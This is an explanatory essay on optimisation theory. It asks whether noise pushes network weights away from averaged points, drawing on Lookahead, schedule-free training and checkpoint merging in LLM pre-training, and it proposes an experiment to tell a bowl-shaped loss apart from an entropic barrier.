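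This leaves the question of curvature open. Zhou and colleagues' theory assumes that the valley walls are equally steep all along the river, which rules out an entropic force, and their loss measurements can't test that assumption. Noise can push the weights away from a midpoint even when its loss is lower than at both ends. For example, the midpoint's loss might be 0.01 lower but its curvature twice as high in 100 directions. Under uniform noise with a temperature of 0.001, the higher curvature would add about 0.035 to the effective loss, more than three times the 0.01 difference, so noise would push the weights away from the midpoint.

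### Training on from an average

Several methods resume training from averaged weights, and the loss often rises at first. An entropic barrier around the averaged point could explain this, because noise should then push the run away from that point. However, the rise alone doesn't show that a barrier exists, because a simple bowl-shaped loss would produce the same rise as batch noise returned the weights to the shell.

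Zhang, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *Lookahead Optimizer*, proposed a method that restarts from an average every few steps. It keeps two sets of weights, "slow" and "fast". In each round, the fast weights start at the slow weights and take k ordinary training steps, and then the slow weights move part of the way towards them. The paper's image experiments usually used k = 5 and moved the slow weights halfway, so each round ended at the mean of the fast weights' starting and final positions.

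The team plotted test accuracy after each of 60 fast steps in the middle of a run. Accuracy often dropped substantially during a round, and the interpolation at the end restored it. This looks like a force that drives the network away from a good point, but their own analysis of a noisy bowl explains it without any barrier. In a direction of curvature h, let p = (1 − αh)^k be the share of a displacement that remains after k steps at learning rate α. With a move of one half, the long-run variance of the slow weights is

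(1 + p)/(3 + p)

times that of ordinary SGD. If αh is 0.1 and k is 5, p is 0.59 and the ratio is 0.44. Five fast steps raise the variance to 0.81 of SGD's level, and the interpolation brings it back to 0.44. Since the excess loss in a bowl is proportional to the variance, it rises and falls in every round.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the slow weights of a ResNet-32 as moving quickly into a region of higher accuracy that SGD had not explored after 20 updates, which is a very short time. By the end of training with a decaying learning rate, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 78.34% accuracy with Lookahead and 78.24% with SGD. The restarts evidently did not lead to a much better region that SGD could not reach.

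Other methods restart less often. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) averages the weights over every training step and begins the next epoch from the average, to make results depend less on the random seed. Li and colleagues report better final results and faster convergence with *Switch EMA*, which does the same with an exponential average. An average is therefore a useful place to continue training from, but starting at a lower loss can help even if noise later moves the weights elsewhere.

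Schedule-free training doesn't restart at all, because it measures the slope close to the running average at every step. *Through the River* writes the method with three sets of weights:

x ← (1 − 1/t)x + (1/t)z

y = (1 − β)z + βx

z ← z − α · (slope at y)

Here t is the step number, z is the fast-moving weights, and y is the point where training computes the gradient. The network the user keeps is x, the running average of z. *AMUSE* describes β as controlling whether the gradient follows the fast weights or the steadier average. With β = 0.95, y lies 95% of the way from z to x.

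*Through the River* tested this with a language model of 124 million weights, using a version of Adam. With β = 0.95, neither learning-rate decay nor further averaging improved x. A short phase of ordinary training from x at a small, falling learning rate barely changed the loss, whereas the same phase sharply lowered the loss of a conventional constant-rate run. With β = 0.1 or 0.5, the extra phase helped, so those averages had moved off the valley floor. A well-tuned run can evidently stay close to its own average throughout training.

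Schedule-free training might stay near a sharp average that the noise in ordinary SGD would push it away from. When the loss is bowl-shaped, gradients are noisy and x has settled at the centre, the variance of y is only 1 − β times that of plain SGD at the same learning rate, or a twentieth when β is 0.95. The entropic push is proportional to this variance, so it is also about twenty times weaker. *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect otherwise. If the loss is roughly bowl-shaped around the run once it nears a minimum, the average is unlikely to leave the low-loss region that the run has traced.

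The language-model restarts in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* come closer to testing SWA, because they resume ordinary training from the mean of several checkpoints. The restarted runs had slightly lower loss at first, but this advantage faded as training continued. The ByteDance team also deliberately made a small model's training fail. After the loss spiked and did not recover, they merged three checkpoints from before the failure and resumed training from the merged weights. The new run got past the spike and continued along the original loss curve.

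Both results are what we would expect from the shell, because the average starts with less noise and further training adds it back. But a barrier that pushed the weights away from the average could produce the same loss curves, so a test to tell the two explanations apart has to track where the weights go.

Restarting training from the averaged point can help test for a barrier. In the bowl with a million dimensions, the mean of 20 independent checkpoints is about 975 from each of them. A run restarted from the mean at the same learning rate returns to the shell at an unrelated place, about 1,414 from every old checkpoint. If a barrier pushed the run towards the flatter surroundings of some checkpoints, it would end closer to those than to the others. Averaging checkpoints from the restarted run would give a clearer answer. On a shell, the mean of 20 new checkpoints is about 316 from the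 old mean, mostly because of noise that averaging has not removed, and the distance shrinks as more checkpoints enter the new mean. If a barrier had driven the run away, the new mean would settle in a flatter place, and adding more checkpoints would not bring it back to the old mean.

A real network also keeps moving toward lower loss in the meantime, which shifts the new mean even without a barrier. The experiment would therefore need matching runs that start from an ordinary checkpoint, and several runs that start from the same mean but use different batches.
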